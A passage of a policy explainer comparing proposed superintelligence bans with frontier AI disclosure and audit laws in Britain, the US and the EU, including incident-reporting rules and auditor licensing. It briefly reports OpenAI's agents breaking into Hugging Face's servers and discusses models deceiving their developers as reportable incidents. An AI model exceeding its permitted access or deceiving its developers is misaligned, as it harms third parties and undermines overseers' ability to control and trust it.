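ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, accepts much of this objection. Its paper *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that stopping American companies is not enough, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly aim to build superintelligence. It also calls a domestic ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". The same criticism applies to part of ControlAI's own bill, which would ban automated AI research in Britain with or without a treaty and would come into force three months after becoming law.

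ControlAI describes the British ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The draft would require the Home Secretary to seek one and help convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. The American bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on a ban in other countries. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home before such an agreement exists. One compromise would be to pass the law now and bring its strictest limits into force only when other countries adopted similar ones. That would protect a country from being overtaken, but each country might wait for the others to act first.

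Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The American bill would make the ban permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it. A government might find it easier to join an agreement that names the conditions for ending the ban, but it would then have an incentive to claim they had been met.

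### What polls can show

Polls show considerable support for stopping superintelligence, but the results depend on the wording. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The second proposal is closer to licensing than to a ban.

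The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. This figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after such proof, so it does not show majority support for the Sanders–Casar bill. Both polls also predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have increased support. Neither result shows whether people would give up an AI system they already use, which the American bill might require.

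### Prospects in Parliament and Congress

Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law unless the British government adopts it or gives it time in the Commons, because bills from individual MPs seldom pass without that help. Such bills can still influence a later government bill, and ministers could use the detailed clauses on inspections and whistleblowers in ControlAI's draft without accepting the ban.

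A researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. The newspaper thought it unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority. Some natural allies also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

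The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has sponsors from both parties but has not got far. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 as its latest action. Elsewhere in Congress, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September 2026 to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

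Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which was elected in November's midterms. Trump will still be president. If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, including many Republican votes.

Casar now hopes to win some of those votes with a narrower bill. In November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans, Reason reported.

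A narrower bill would avoid the arguments over deception, weapons and what counts as superhuman, but it would depend entirely on a good definition of recursive self-improvement. The present bill uses the term once, without defining it. When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the present bill. If he reused its test of a model's capacity, the company in the example would still have to give up its model. But if he used the British test of material autonomy, the company could keep the model and continue using it for research, provided its engineers approved each stage.

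## Frontier AI laws that require disclosure and audits but forbid no research

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to explain how they manage risk and to report incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. No frontier AI law passed so far would stop the company in the previous section's example from training its model or letting that model lead a quarter of the company's research. CSIS found that the strictest American state bills failed, while those that passed mostly required what leading companies were already doing.

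### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company that puts the model on the European market must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing that total or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

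A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computing used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users. The provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through delegated rules unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, which makes the threshold much easier to change than Britain's 14-day limit.

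Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and restrict access to it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

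The Act is weakest at regulating work inside the laboratory, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. A company that built a dangerous model and kept it for its own research outside Europe would probably have no obligations to the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has nonetheless said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to the news site Arab48.

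### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

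SB 53 covers more of what happens inside AI companies than the European law does. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest of these developers and a trivial sum for the largest.

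From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies as California's law. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

Illinois' SB 315 resembles the other two but adds yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditing has been the hardest duty to get through a state legislature. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required an outside evaluation but lost that requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so developers there need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety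 Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill.

### What the laws have produced so far

Most of these duties are less than a year old and have produced few results. The largest developers now publish safety frameworks, but most of them did so before any law required it. Under SB 53, a company can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI, which had written the framework and was free to change it, replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

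California has not yet published any figures on incident reports. Its first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that the summary may leave out some important cases. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers but hurt nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August it asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models for this kind of behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

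The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending formal requests for information to two groups of companies in late August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. It asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 others about copyright and why they had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. A request is an early step in an investigation and does not mean a company has broken the law. No fine under any of these laws had become public by early December 2026.

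### The case for learning first

Supporters of this route think legislators know too little to set fixed limits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that a law passed too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one passed too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers choose their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and the state collects enough information to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

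Kaplow's analysis supports this order, and a regulator could use incident reports to learn which faults recur often enough to justify a rule. Keeping technical criteria out of the statute also spares the legislature from voting again each time a test goes out of date.

The evidence is useful only if officials can interpret it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the European evaluation unit at 36. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so the unit began with about one person per model. If there are 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, as forecast, and companies offer them all in Europe, a staff of 36 would have about three to nine models each. Recruiting is hard because the same few experts are in demand everywhere. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic,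 another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 also does not specify what should happen after the evidence is collected. *Trust but Verify* treats the law as a first step and argues that California should get fuller information about serious incidents and respond to recursive self-improvement.

### When companies write their own safety rules

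The main criticism of the state laws is that they do not require a developer's framework to be any good. A company can comply with SB 53 by promising little and doing it, but may violate the law if it falls slightly short of an ambitious promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. Publicity encourages companies to promise more, since customers, journalists and employees can compare frameworks, but its effect is weak when every company is racing.

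The European law is stricter on this point because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can fine a company whose safeguards are inadequate. Many providers intend to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, under which they decide what level of risk is acceptable and explain why. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission will challenge those decisions.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change shows how little a company's own commitment may bind it. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

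Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It reduced its commitments but disclosed more, promising regular public risk reports, some of which METR later reviewed.

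California's SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge. Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with the law, so the pledge was probably never legally binding. Even if the framework had included the pledge, the company could have removed it and published a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's argument about competitors is a good reason for one company not to pause alone, but also for a law that binds all of them.

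### Licensing the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would help make frameworks adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows no progress beyond referral to committee. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the independent organisations that judge those frameworks.

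The duties depend on a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. A large developer, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. It could not develop a frontier model without filing a yearly ownership statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the bill gives the under secretary no grounds for refusing a complete and accurate statement.

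The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a licensed auditor only for very large developers, those with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period. The auditor would see unredacted records and report at least every six months to the company and the government at the same time. It would judge whether the company's precautions reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard depends heavily on the auditor's own expectations, so an auditor who expected AI to cure most major diseases might accept a considerable chance of disaster.

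A bad report would also have fairly mild consequences. The company would have 14 days to describe its response and would have to publish a redacted version of the report. Section 5 of the bill sets fines for refusing access or misreporting, but not for failing an assessment. The under secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory, though the relevant clause could refer to the auditors rather than the developers.

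If an auditor found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Developers had none of these protections when officials restricted models in June. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk.

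Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because auditors could change their methods without an amendment to the statute. He expects competition to improve those methods, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent auditor. But a developer that chooses its own auditor may want a lenient one. To discourage this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly review of auditors' independence, and an auditor could lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe. The bill also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of their reasons to be careful.

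King points out two gaps. First, a research company that spent more than $10 billion but had no revenue would escape the strictest tier. (It would also escape the middle tier.) Second, the under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The timetable also looks optimistic. The main regulations would be due within 180 days and would go through the ordinary federal rulemaking process, which Mark and Scher estimate can take seven to eight months.

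The table compares the bill with the laws already passed. It leaves out the Illinois law, which differs from the other state laws mainly in its audit provisions.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate other models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
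| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
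| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers for spending and revenue | Report incidents within 72 hours; yearly audit for large developers; licensed auditor for the largest | Under secretary for AI security; Secretary of Commerce for suspensions | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying a suspension |

### Federal law and the states

The bill's sponsors disagree about whether it should replace the state laws. An earlier draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The narrower version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Companies would follow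 one set of rules, but states could no longer try stricter ones, as Illinois did with audits.

In November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of that month, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so she may not need many Republican votes in the House, though Trump could still veto the bill. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, research that Casar wants to ban.
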